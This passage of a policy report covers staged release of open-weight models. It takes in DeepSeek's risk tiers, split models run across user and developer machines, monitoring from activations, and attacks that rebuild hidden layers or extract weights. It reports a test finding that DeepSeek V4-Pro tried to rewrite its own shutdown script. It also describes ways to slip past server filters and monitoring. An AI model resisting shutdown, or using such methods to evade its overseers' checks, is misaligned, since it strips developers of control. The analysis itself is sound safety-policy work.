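The policy covers four risk areas: large-scale cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons at any step from design to use, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying decision-makers whose choices have major consequences. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. The Beijing News reporter 赵 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that DeepSeek includes under this heading a model that copies or improves itself, seeks power, or resists changes to its goals.

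DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading models that companies offer only through controlled access. It does this separately in each area and ignores overall rankings, because a model that is mediocre on average could still lead in hacking. Based on the comparison, DeepSeek places the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
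|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without server filters, and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 80 (both scores are invented). A new DeepSeek model that scores 55 is in L1 for hacking, one that scores 70 is in L2, and one that scores 85 is in L3. If the model that scores 55 also matches the best closed models at manipulation, it is in L3 for manipulation, and DeepSeek cannot publish its weights under the ordinary procedure.

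程 (2026), a reporter for the technology site Zhidx, gives the fullest account of the conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. For an L2 model, DeepSeek must apply its safeguards strictly and give priority to those that still work after release. These could include careful filtering of the training data, but not a filter on DeepSeek's own servers. The company must also test the model without server filters, consider a staged release and get explicit approval from its ethics committee. Because DeepSeek only has to consider a staged release, it could decide against one and still meet the condition.

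An L3 model needs a safety margin, which is the distance between the risk that remains after safeguards and a red line that DeepSeek has decided not to cross. DeepSeek takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The five red lines span the four areas, and each depends on where people would use the model, who might cause harm and what the model would enable them to do. If the margin is too small, DeepSeek does not publish the model. The company can respond to an unacceptable risk by pausing the release, substituting another version of the model or removing the dangerous abilities, according to *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the news site iFeng.

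#### What the tests can establish

DeepSeek tests what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for that kind of release reduce the risk enough. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a Yicai report, notes that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. This distinction matters for a hosted model but is less reassuring for downloadable weights, because someone can fine-tune a model that never deceives anyone until it does so routinely.

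The requirement to test without server filters follows from the same difference between the two kinds of release, since people who download the weights run the model without the provider's filters. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its V4-Pro model, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and in 12% with them.

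Testing without the filters is still less demanding than the tests OpenAI and Thinking Machines used, because it leaves in place the model's own safety training, which an attacker can remove with little further training. None of the press accounts of DeepSeek's policy mentions hostile fine-tuning. If DeepSeek doesn't test for it, a model could refuse enough requests to be placed in L1, then turn out to be far more capable after an afternoon of further training. DeepSeek could fix this fairly easily by assigning the tier according to the most dangerous version of the model that its own staff can produce.

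#### A standard that moves

A model's tier can change without any change to the model. In the example above, a DeepSeek model that scores 70 is in L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, although it is as capable as before and defenders have had no extra time to prepare.

Holding the model back would then achieve little, but the rule also lets the least careful developer set the standard for every developer with a similar rule, and small increases in risk can add up. DeepSeek partly addresses this by requiring a record of a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, along with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. It is less clear what the company would do if the marginal contribution seemed acceptable but the cumulative one did not.

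The threshold for the top tier also moves. When the leading closed models improve, a model that was in L3 can fall to L2 and no longer need a documented margin. A fixed red line would avoid this problem, which is a reason to apply the red-line analysis to L1 models too, at least occasionally.

#### Who decides, and who can check

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires the people who evaluate models to be independent of those who manage releases. This separation is useful, but the committee above them includes product staff and managers, who have commercial reasons to want a release.

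DeepSeek promises that the model card, which describes a model at release, will confirm that the company carried out the assessment, summarise the results and explain the decision. The company can keep its analysis of an L3 model's margin internal, so an outsider could learn that DeepSeek found the margin sufficient without learning how large it was. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement where it could have set numerical limits. Liu doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety and profit conflict. With this much of the reasoning private, outsiders would find it difficult to detect a broken promise.

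After release, DeepSeek plans to monitor public reports and research about its models and to take feedback. Its licence and usage terms are also supposed to cover the four kinds of harm. ChinaTechNews says DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use them. The prohibitions would therefore have to come from separate terms, and serious criminals would ignore them in either document.

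TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek remains committed to open weights. The policy is too new to show how DeepSeek will apply it to a model that the company badly wants to publish. How DeepSeek handles its first L3 model will be much better evidence than the policy's text.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and delays for other reasons

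Moonshot, another Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. This appears to be a short staged release, with 12 days of hosted access followed by the full model.

The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

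But removing data is part of training, which Moonshot had finished before the launch, so it doesn't explain why the weights came 12 days later. It is unclear whether safety had anything to do with the gap, and the dates alone are no evidence that it did. A company might delay releasing weights to sell exclusive access for a while, prepare its download files or give hosting companies time to adapt their software. The case is an example of trying to make a model less dangerous, and there is no good basis for counting it as a success or a failure of staging.

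The approach may have some promise. Thinking Machines suspects that dangerous knowledge in biology often comes from particular documents about methods and materials, which a developer could leave out without making the model worse at other things, but it admits that a capable model might work out what is missing. Moonshot's result is consistent with both ideas, since filtering helped a little but left most of the ability in place. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to reduce their advanced models' hacking abilities.

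A delay is easier to recognise as a safety measure when the developer says in advance what it is waiting for and uses the time to look for evidence that could change its plans. Altman's July 2025 postponement of gpt-oss, which was about risk, meets at least the second part of this standard, because the company said it was running further tests. His June postponement of the same weights does not, because it was not about risk. Altman said the research team had done something unexpected and impressive that needed more time.

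ChinaTechNews points out that users abroad may find DeepSeek's best models available only through its API, which the company can charge for. If DeepSeek withholds an L3 model under its policy and keeps its margin analysis internal, outsiders will not be able to tell whether it did so because the model was too dangerous or because it was too valuable to give away. Publishing the analysis, or showing it to an independent reviewer, would help both the company and the public if its safety reasons were genuine.

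### Mythos Preview as a comparison

Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview is a clearer example of staging for safety, even though Anthropic kept the weights private. In April 2026 the company reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic then chose the first users for their ability to fix such flaws.

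The choice of first users matters more than the order of the stages. If Moonshot's 12 days of hosted access were open to every customer, an attacker could have started on the same day as a defender. Anthropic's partners had a head start over attackers. An open-weight developer could also give partners early access, since this doesn't require keeping the weights private forever, but it would have to finish the defensive work before releasing them.

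Mythos Preview is also the only recent case here with substantial figures on what people did during a stage. Anthropic's counts of flaws and patches are useful intermediate results, but they do not measure how many attacks the programme prevented. Without the programme, attackers might have found some of the flaws within days, while others might have stayed undiscovered for years.

The open-weight cases lack even intermediate figures of this kind. The gpt-oss and Inkling studies measured what the models could do before release, but not what people did with them afterwards, and neither case has a comparison with a version released more gradually. Moonshot's score measures a model's ability, not the effect of a 12-day delay. DeepSeek's policy has no track record yet. Staging may prevent a great deal of harm or almost none, and we can't tell which from these releases.

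A developer could collect better data without running a risky experiment. Before giving defenders early access, it could record which software products the programme would cover. It could then compare how quickly attackers exploited new flaws in those products and in similar products outside the programme. The comparison would be imperfect because large companies with good security teams are more likely to join, but the developer would still learn more from it than from a count of patches.

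### How long a stage stays useful

In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI (2026), puts the gap at six to seven months. The two estimates overlap and come from different analyses, so the higher October figure does not show that the gap has grown.

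The estimated gap is shorter for general ability than for hacking. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model in early December. Open-weight models could lag further in hacking because some developers deliberately limit that ability, but Epoch's estimate cannot reflect Moonshot's filtering because it came out a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model that raises its maker's score from 33% to 81% in one generation could also have made the October figure out of date.

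These gaps are already a kind of unplanned stage. If a closed model can find a certain class of flaws in January, and open-weight models reach the same level between May and August, defenders with access to the closed model have had four to seven months to look for those flaws. Delaying the open weights by another 12 days adds only 6% to 10% to that time, so it helps those defenders much less than the early start does.

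Early access to an open-weight model is more useful to people who could not use the closed model because it was too expensive, was unavailable where they were, or refused their requests. Their time to prepare begins when the open-weight developer gives them access. A software maintainer who gets a new model 12 days before the public has 12 days to prepare, even if a bank's security team was already using the closed model in January.

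The gap also affects how DeepSeek's tiers would work. L2 lies between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones, so it currently covers roughly half a year of progress in hacking. If open-weight models caught up completely, L2 would disappear. Any model that matched the best open-weight model would also match the best closed one, so DeepSeek's strictest rule would apply, and the company would have to find a documented safety margin before publishing it. This would happen just when withholding a model would make the least difference to what attackers could already get.

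## How a model split between user and developer runs, and what control it leaves

A split model performs the same calculation as an ordinary one, but on two machines. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, write a transformer with L layers as a chain:

f = φ_L ∘ ... ∘ φ_1

Each φ is one layer, and the small circle means that the layer on its left takes the output of the layer on its right as its input, so the calculation runs from φ_1 to φ_L. The embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, comes before φ_1, and the output step, which scores the possible next tokens, comes after φ_L.

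A developer can cut this chain between any two layers, because a layer works the same way whether its input comes from the same machine or over the internet. The examples below use a model the size of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. At two bytes per number, the activations for one token take up about 8 KB wherever the cut is made. In the examples, the developer keeps four layers private and gives users the other 28.

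### One token on three routes

Suppose a user has typed "The capital of France is" and the model has to choose the next token.

If the private layers are at the bottom, near the input, the developer keeps layers 1 to 4. The user's computer sends the tokens themselves, which take a few bytes each. The server runs the embedding step and the four private layers, then returns about 8 KB of activations per token. The user's computer runs layers 5 to 32, picks "Paris" and sends that token to the server to start the next step. The developer therefore receives the prompt and almost all of the reply as text, even though the user's computer runs most of the layers.

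Giving users the embedding table would hide very little of their text from the company. *A Split-and-Privatize Framework for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023) warns that a company can easily turn embeddings back into text by matching each one to the nearest entry in the table.

If the private layers are in the middle, say layers 15 to 18, the user's computer embeds the tokens and runs the first 14 layers. It sends about 8 KB per token to the server, which runs the four private layers and sends about 8 KB back. Neither transfer contains text. The user's computer then finishes the calculation and picks "Paris".

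In *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) built a working split of this kind with Mistral 7B. The user's machine ran the first two and last two layers, and a rented server ran the 28 in between. Cunningham wanted to keep text away from a cloud company while using as little local hardware as possible, so the user held only a small part of the model. A developer splitting a model for safety would give users most of it, but the messages between the user's machine and the server would be the same size.

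If the private layers are at the top, near the output, the user's computer runs layers 1 to 28 and sends the server about 8 KB per token. The server runs the last four layers and the output step, picks "Paris" and returns it. The server could instead return scores for all of the roughly 32,000 tokens in Mistral 7B's vocabulary, but that would take about 64 KB and give more help to anyone trying to copy the private layers.

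| Private layers | User sends, per token | Server returns, per token | What the developer receives as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom (1–4) | The token, a few bytes | Activations, about 8 KB | The prompt and the reply |
| Middle (15–18) | Activations, about 8 KB | Activations, about 8 KB | Nothing |
| Top (29–32) | Activations, about 8 KB | The chosen token, a few bytes | The reply |

### Why every new token needs the server

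Each layer uses information from earlier tokens. To avoid recomputing it, the layer stores two lists of numbers for every token so far, a key and a value, in what is called the attention cache. In a split model, each machine keeps the cache for its own layers, so the server holds the cache for the private layers.

Moving the cache back and forth would be wasteful, because it grows with every token. In a standard transformer of this size, the keys and values for one token take 16 KB per layer, although many newer models store less. Four private layers would need 64 KB per token, or roughly 260 MB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens. With the cache on the server, the user's machine sends only the 8 KB for the newest token. Cunningham's server deletes a conversation's cache after five minutes of inactivity. The user's machine would then presumably have to resend the activations for the whole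 conversation.

A prompt can go through in a single exchange because all its tokens are already known. In the middle split, a 100-token prompt requires sending about 800 KB in each direction. A 100-token reply takes about 100 exchanges, because each token has to go through all 32 layers before the next can be computed. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (2024) describes the same loop for a model in three parts, which repeats until the model produces an end-of-text token. Some techniques involve guessing several tokens ahead to save time, but the server still has to check the guesses.

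The output of a private layer depends on all the text so far, so users cannot collect these outputs in advance and then generate new text offline. This gives the developer control over a split model. In principle, one private layer would be enough, provided that users could not rebuild it or do without it.

### Fine-tuning across the boundary

During fine-tuning, software compares the model's predictions with the correct text and measures the error. It then works backwards from the output to calculate gradients, which measure how a small change in each activation or weight would affect the error. To train a layer, the software needs gradients that have passed through every layer between it and the output. How much help users need from the developer therefore depends on where the private layers are.

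Private layers at the bottom cause the least trouble, because all the public layers are above them. A user can send the training text through the server once, save the activations, and then train layers 5 to 32 offline as many times as needed. A dataset of a million tokens would produce about 8 GB of activations. *A Split-and-Privatize Framework* describes the same shortcut with the roles reversed. If the customer holds the bottom layers and does not change them, the customer can compute all the activations at the start and send them to the company together.

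With private layers at the top, gradients can reach the public layers only by passing through the private ones. At every training step, the server has to calculate them and return another 8 KB per token. A developer could decline to offer this service, or offer it only to customers it has checked.

A middle split combines the two cases. Users can train layers 19 to 32 with saved activations if they keep the lower layers fixed, but training layers 1 to 14 requires the server. Training both ends at once takes four messages per step: activations to the server and back, then gradients to the server and back. For a batch of 1,000 tokens, each message is about 8 MB.

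While customers train their own layers, the developer can calculate gradients through the private layers and keep those layers' weights fixed, so a single copy serves everyone. If customers could train the private layers too, the developer would have to store a separate version or add-on for each customer, as companies do when they offer fine-tuning through an API.

#### Who gets to see the training text

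When the private layers are at the top, the server normally measures the error, so the user has to send it the correct answers. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that this reveals the whole training text, because a language model's correct answers are the same text shifted by one token. The survey treats this as a privacy problem and recommends a three-part split, in which the user holds both ends of the model and measures the error locally. But a developer worried about misuse can use the training text to check whether a customer is training the model on malicious code.

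Keeping the answers local does not fully hide the training text either. *The Art of Mixology* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that reconstruct it from the activations the user sends or from the gradients that later cross the boundary. Combining the two works better than using either alone.

#### What users can do with the public layers

Users can study and compress the public layers without the developer's help. Those who hold the bottom 28 layers can also run text through them and train a small new output stage, for example to sort medical notes by urgency. This would work offline and might be good enough for a narrow task. Users who hold only the upper layers can do less, because those layers need activations that only the private layers produce.

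Hiding a few layers does not seem to limit customisation much. Huang, Li and colleagues hid either the bottom two or the top two of the 80 layers in Meta's Llama 2 70B, then adapted the model to code, maths, medicine, finance, law and alignment (how a model should respond to people). The two positions gave similar results, but hiding more layers left less room for customisation. The researchers aimed to protect companies from theft and placed the hidden layers in secure hardware at the customer's site, so their results don't show how practical it would be to send gradients over the internet for thousands of training steps.

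### What the developer still controls

The user can't generate any token of a reply without the developer's cooperation, so the developer can require an account, check who the user is, count the tokens the user generates and cut off access at any point, as with an API. Monitoring is harder than with an API, for reasons that depend on where the private layers are.

Rate limits are most useful against harms that require volume. At 200 tokens per message, a limit of 100,000 tokens allows 500 phishing emails a day, enough to be a nuisance but too few for a large-scale campaign. The same limit would do almost nothing to stop someone who wanted a few pages of advice on making a pathogen more dangerous.

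Closing an account also has more effect than it would with an open-weight model. The banned user still has the public layers, including any fine-tuned version, but can no longer run the full model. Someone could remove the refusals from the public layers and upload the result, as people have done with thousands of open-weight models, but everyone who downloaded it would need access to the developer's server to run it. The uploader could pass other people's requests through a single account, but the developer could spot the unusual traffic unless the uploader spread it over many accounts.

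A developer could also replace the private layers after discovering a problem, but the public layers, and any versions users have fine-tuned, were trained to work with the activations that the old private layers produced. A small correction might cause no trouble, but a change large enough to remove a dangerous ability could easily break customers' products.

If the stage goes well, the developer can complete the release by publishing the missing layers. One layer of this size has about 220 million weights, so four layers make a file of less than 2 GB. Anyone who stole that file could also complete the release. The secret key that El Feghali and colleagues propose would be even smaller, but anyone who received it could run the full model without a server, so the developer could not control individual requests.

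### What users can still undo

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and users of a split model can still fine-tune the layers they hold, which in these examples are 28 of the 32. Huang, Li and colleagues adapted Llama 2 70B's alignment with two layers hidden. They did not try to remove refusals, but there is little reason to expect two hidden layers to protect the model's safety training.

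Private layers at the top give somewhat better protection if the developer refuses to return gradients. But users could train the public layers against a rough substitute for the private ones, or use a method that requires no gradients, such as removing the refusal direction from the activations. A user could remove that direction in all 28 public layers, although it is unclear how much of the refusal the four private layers would restore.

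The developer can still put filters on its server, and their usefulness depends on the split:

- With private layers at the top, the server produces the reply, so a filter can check the text before the user receives it.
- With private layers at the bottom, a filter can check the prompt before the model runs. It can also check the reply, but always one token late, because the user's machine picks each token before sending it to the server. The developer can cut off a dangerous answer partway through but cannot withhold the beginning.
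- With private layers in the middle, the server never receives text, so an ordinary text filter has nothing to check.

Users can also try to get around these filters. Someone could fine-tune the public layers to write replies in a private code, much as attackers can disguise harmful data on a fine-tuning service. Where the server accepts activations, a user can send any list of 4,096 numbers, even one that didn't come from real text and was designed to make the private layers behave in ways no ordinary prompt would cause.

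### Recovering text from activations

To monitor prompts in a middle or top split, the developer has to work from activations. Researchers have studied closely whether this is possible, but nearly all of them treat the server, not the user, as the threat. An attack that succeeds in these studies might therefore work as a monitoring tool for a developer that wants to detect misuse.

Cunningham tested a fairly weak attack, which used a small neural network trained on activations paired with the tokens that produced them. The network guessed each token separately. It recovered about 59% of tokens with two local input layers, 44% with four, 45% with six, and 35% with eight. Always guessing common words would recover about 3% to 5%.

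These figures come from a test set of only 221 examples, and repeated runs differed by about ten percentage points in either direction. The overall decline is probably real, but the exact numbers are unreliable. Cunningham considers them a lower bound because an attacker with more data or some knowledge of which words tend to follow each other would do better.

#### When the server knows the user's layers

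Cunningham also assumed that whoever runs the server does not know the weights of the user's layers. This is reasonable when a hospital has adapted those layers itself and rents a server from a stranger. It does not hold when the server belongs to the developer that published the layers, because the developer already has their weights.

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker that does have a copy. The attack starts with random embeddings and runs them through the copied layers. It compares the result with the activations the user sent, adjusts the embeddings to make the two more alike, and repeats this up to 2,000 times. It then replaces each embedding with the nearest real token.

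Fan and colleagues tested the method on ten models with up to 30 billion parameters, using general questions and conversations between patients and doctors. With five layers on the user's side, it usually recovered more than 98% of tokens. The lowest rates, about 92%, were for the smallest Falcon3 model.

This success has a theoretical basis in a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, cited by Fan and colleagues, that different texts almost certainly produce different activations in a language model. If so, the activations identify the text exactly, and the remaining question is how hard the text is to recover from them.

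Recovering the text does get harder in deeper layers. This matters because the user's machine would run 14 layers in the middle split and 28 in the top split. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on activations throughout the 32 layers of a Llama 2 model, using 479 short texts. Success is measured by an F1 score, which falls when an attack misses tokens or adds wrong ones and reaches 100 when all the tokens match.

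| Layer | F1 score | Texts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 53% |
| 16 | 69 | 32% |
| 24 | 75 | 27% |
| 32 | 56 | 4% |

In the table, the layer 2 results come from the attack that Dong and colleagues designed for shallow layers, and the other rows come from the one they designed for deep layers. They got better results on longer texts, recovering a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model with an F1 score of 87. Larger models weren't safer. On a set of mental health questions, the score was 88 for a model with 70 billion parameters and 79 for one with 8 billion under the same settings.

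So a developer that knows the public layers can probably recover much of what users write, even when the private layers are near the top. But the method has two practical problems for monitoring.

The attacks take too long for any developer to run on every request, although a developer could run them on a few suspicious accounts. Fan and colleagues' attack took about seven minutes per prompt on a single consumer graphics card, for a model with 8 billion parameters and prompts that averaged about 36 tokens. Dong and colleagues found that attacking the 70-billion-parameter model took seven times as long as attacking a small one.

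For routine checks, training a classifier on the activations themselves would take less computation. Dong and colleagues mention earlier research that used activations from deep layers to detect attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a classifier only has to recognise that a request is about nerve agents, for example, without recovering its words.

A small mistake can also change the meaning. Dong and colleagues' attack turned "friend" into "boyfriend". In an example from *DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026), a patient with severe nausea and a pulse of 132 became one with "potential diarrhea" and a pulse of 110. A developer could reasonably use text like this to decide which accounts to investigate, but it would be poor evidence for banning someone.

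### Why monitoring and privacy conflict

A hospital might choose a split model to avoid sending patient records to another company. But if it runs the public layers exactly as published, the developer can probably recover most of those records, so the hospital gains little over using an ordinary API. Having to run an attack to recover the records might deter casual snooping, but it wouldn't stop a determined employee or a hacker who had broken into the server.

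The hospital's options for protecting itself have had mixed results so far. Fan and colleagues added random noise to the activations from a small Qwen3 model. At the second-strongest setting, their attack still recovered about 87% of the tokens in general questions. At the strongest, it recovered about 3%, but the model's replies were useless. Running more layers locally helped somewhat. With half of the numbers in each activation set to zero, recovery fell from 99% with two local layers to 70% with seven.

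More sophisticated ways of disguising the text have not been reliable either. DeepInvert attacked ObfusLM, a defence that scrambles a model's vocabulary and blends similar words together, and recovered 73.5% of tokens, compared with 26.2% for the best earlier attack. In its tests on writing text and labelling individual words, defences that left the model useful also left enough information to recover much of the input. Some defences did better on simpler tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, probably because the server needs much less information to do them.

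Newer defences may do better. Chen and colleagues' method inserts secret tokens, blends a text's activations with those of other texts, and separates them again after the server returns the result. They report that a model fine-tuned this way performs about as well as one trained normally and resists text recovery better than earlier defences do. Fan and colleagues also propose more targeted noise, which they say protects the text with only a small loss of quality.

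But anything that hides a hospital's records from the developer can also hide an attacker's requests. Cunningham recommends that users fine-tune their local layers so that the server no longer has the current weights. Someone who fine-tunes the public layers to remove refusals gets some of this protection as a side effect.

When Dong and colleagues knew the exact weights of a Llama 3 model, they could recover mental health questions with F1 scores above 90. They then attacked two models derived from it, after training their own copy to imitate each one. Their best score fell to 43 for a version fine-tuned on medical text and to 31 for Meta's updated Llama 3.1.

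A different attack was less affected by changes to the model. It used a separate language model trained to translate activations into text, and a translator trained for one version of Llama still scored up to 79 on another. So fine-tuning the public layers does not make monitoring impossible. However, these models had not been fine-tuned to hide anything, and someone trying to confuse the developer could probably disrupt monitoring more.

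The developer can most easily read the text of people who run the public layers unchanged, and they are probably the least likely to be doing anything wrong. If the developer could reliably detect activations from altered layers, it could refuse to serve anyone who sent them, but honest users would then lose the freedom to customise the model, which is one of the main reasons to give them the layers.

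A developer therefore has to decide which of the two it cares about more. If it wants to monitor use, it should put the private layers at the bottom. It then receives the prompt and the reply directly as text, and users can still fine-tune the rest of the model offline. Huang, Li and colleagues also found that hidden bottom layers were much harder to copy than hidden top layers. The developer should tell users plainly that this arrangement gives them no more privacy than an ordinary API.

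A middle split with strong defences is the better choice for a developer that wants to protect users' text, but the developer would then have to rely mainly on checking who its users are and limiting how much they can do. That might be acceptable for a few hundred hospitals that have signed contracts, but it would be a poor way to offer a dangerous model to anyone who signs up with an email address.

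## Whether users can rebuild the private layers

A developer controls a split model only as long as users cannot rebuild the private layers or do without them. The attacker in this section is a user who has all the public layers, can send requests to the full model, and knows the design of the private layers but not their weights. The attacker can also see the data passed between the public and private layers. This data reveals the least when the private layers are at the top and the server returns only a single token.

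Some attackers want the exact weights, though most of them would do just as well with substitute layers, which have different weights but produce answers of similar quality when joined to the public layers. An attacker can also ignore the public layers and use ordinary distillation, which trains another model to imitate the complete model's answers. *DistillGuard* (2026) points out that this requires no knowledge of the original's design and works with standard fine-tuning tools.

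Distillation threatens fully closed models too. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) copied services built on BERT, an early language model, without using any real training data. Even random sequences of words worked as queries, with some adjustments for each task. Copying was easier because attacker and victim had both started from a public model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites a US House bill on the issue from April 2026, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. Since attackers can distill a model through its API even when none of its layers are public, a developer considering a split needs to know how much easier the public layers make copying.

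### What an API revealed about closed models

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes the first attack to extract exact weights from commercial language models through an API. The attack recovered the output matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token. A model calculates tens of thousands of scores from one or two thousand numbers, so the scores are highly redundant, and collecting enough of them reveals the matrix. At the time, OpenAI and Google let users see the probabilities of the most likely tokens and raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, and the attack used both features.

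| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the activation's length | Cost of the whole output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had permitted the experiment and confirmed the lengths. To protect the weights, the researchers did not extract the matrices of the three models with estimates. The two matrices they did extract were nearly identical to the originals, apart from a change of coordinates that cannot be determined from the scores alone.

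OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Among other defences, Carlini and colleagues suggest forbidding requests that both adjust token scores and return probabilities, because the attack costs ten times as much without the probabilities. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still return scores for the top 20 tokens. Returning only the chosen token is not a complete defence if users can still adjust the scores. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026), researchers recovered the whole output matrix of a small model (512 × 64 entries) that way.

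Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond one layer, because the layers below are not linear. This is less reassuring for a split model than for a closed one, because users of a split model may already have the layers below. Suppose the developer of a model the size of Mistral 7B hid only the output matrix and returned all the scores. Users would know the 4,096 numbers going into the matrix and every score coming out. About 4,096 such input-output pairs would give them enough linear equations to solve for all the weights. The private part therefore has to include at least one complete transformer layer, and the server should return as little as it can.

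### Training a substitute for the missing layers

*On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on substitutes for the private layers. It is another version of the customisation study discussed in the previous section. The paper is about theft and secure hardware, but its attackers face much the same task as users of a split model whose private layers are on a server.

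The experiments covered Llama2-70B, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion). The attack set had 51,000 examples, half exam-style questions and half general instructions. The attacker kept the public layers, replaced the private ones with layers of random weights, and trained the resulting model to imitate the original. One version of the attack trained the whole model, another trained only the replacement layers, and a third trained the replacement layers to reproduce the private layers' outputs.

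Huang and colleagues measured success with what they call the distillation ratio, which is the copy's score on a test divided by the original's. If the original gets 80% of questions right and the copy gets 60%, the ratio is 75%. They averaged the ratio over 16 tests of reasoning, reading, knowledge, code, maths and general ability.

On Llama2-70B, the average ratio was about 78% with only the last layer hidden, 22% with bottom layers hidden and 23% with everything hidden. All three versions of the attack gave almost the same results. The pattern was the same for the smaller models (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2), whose ratios were between 74% and 89% with the last layer hidden and between 22% and 25% with bottom layers hidden.

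For the 22% result, the paper's text gives the hidden share of Llama2-70B's parameters as 1.25%, but its table gives 2.50%. The table is almost certainly right, because the individual test scores are identical to those in a separate experiment that hid the bottom two of the model's 80 layers, or 2.5%. In the table, 1.25% is the figure for hiding only the last layer.

The table gives the scores behind these averages. The second column has the original model's score, and the next three have the scores of copies made with different layers hidden.

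| Test for Llama2-70B | Original | Top two hidden | Bottom two hidden | All hidden | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics, two choices) | 80.7 | 79.1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 50 |
| ARC-easy (school science, four choices) | 80.4 | 76.3 | 25.6 | 25.2 | 25 |
| MMLU (exam questions, four choices) | 63.1 | 63.6 | 23.2 | 23.0 | 25 |
| TriviaQA (open questions) | 73.5 | 52.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
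| GSM8K (maths problems) | 53.2 | 27.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 25.0 | 13.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the top two layers hidden, the copy nearly matched the original on multiple-choice questions but scored only about half as well in maths and code. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs a model that can write working code, so the maths and code scores matter more for misuse than the multiple-choice scores. The MMLU result also overstates the copy's ability, because half of the attack set came from MMLU's practice material. With the last layer of Llama2-7B hidden, the copy scored 110% of the original's result on MMLU.

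#### How SOLID chooses the layers

Training a copy for every possible choice of hidden layers would take a long time, so Huang and colleagues devised a shortcut called SOLID. It hides layers one at a time from the bottom up. At each step, it fills the hidden layers with random weights and measures the model's loss, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. There is no training at this point. SOLID stops at the smallest number of layers *l* for which

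loss with layers 1 to *l* randomised ≥ 0.95 × loss with all layers randomised.

For Llama2-7B, the loss with all layers randomised is 11.19, so the threshold is 10.63. Randomising the first layer alone gives a loss of 11.11, and SOLID stops there. Randomising the second-to-last layer gives only 3.06.

This rule measures how badly the model is broken before the attacker starts to repair it. Huang and colleagues argue that this damage predicts the result after the attack, because training moves the weights of a large network only slightly. But in the formula they cite, this movement is proportional to the size of the attack set, so the prediction should get worse as attackers collect more data. With their own attack set, the prediction did well for the four smaller models, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98, but failed for OPT-350M, a still smaller model, where the correlation was only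 −0.33.

#### What users could still customise

Hiding the layers that SOLID chose only slightly lowered the scores users could reach by fine-tuning. With the bottom two layers hidden, fine-tuning raised Llama2-70B's maths score from 53.2 to 62.4, compared with 64.1 when users had every layer. Its code score rose from 24.9 to 44.0, compared with 44.6 when users had every layer.

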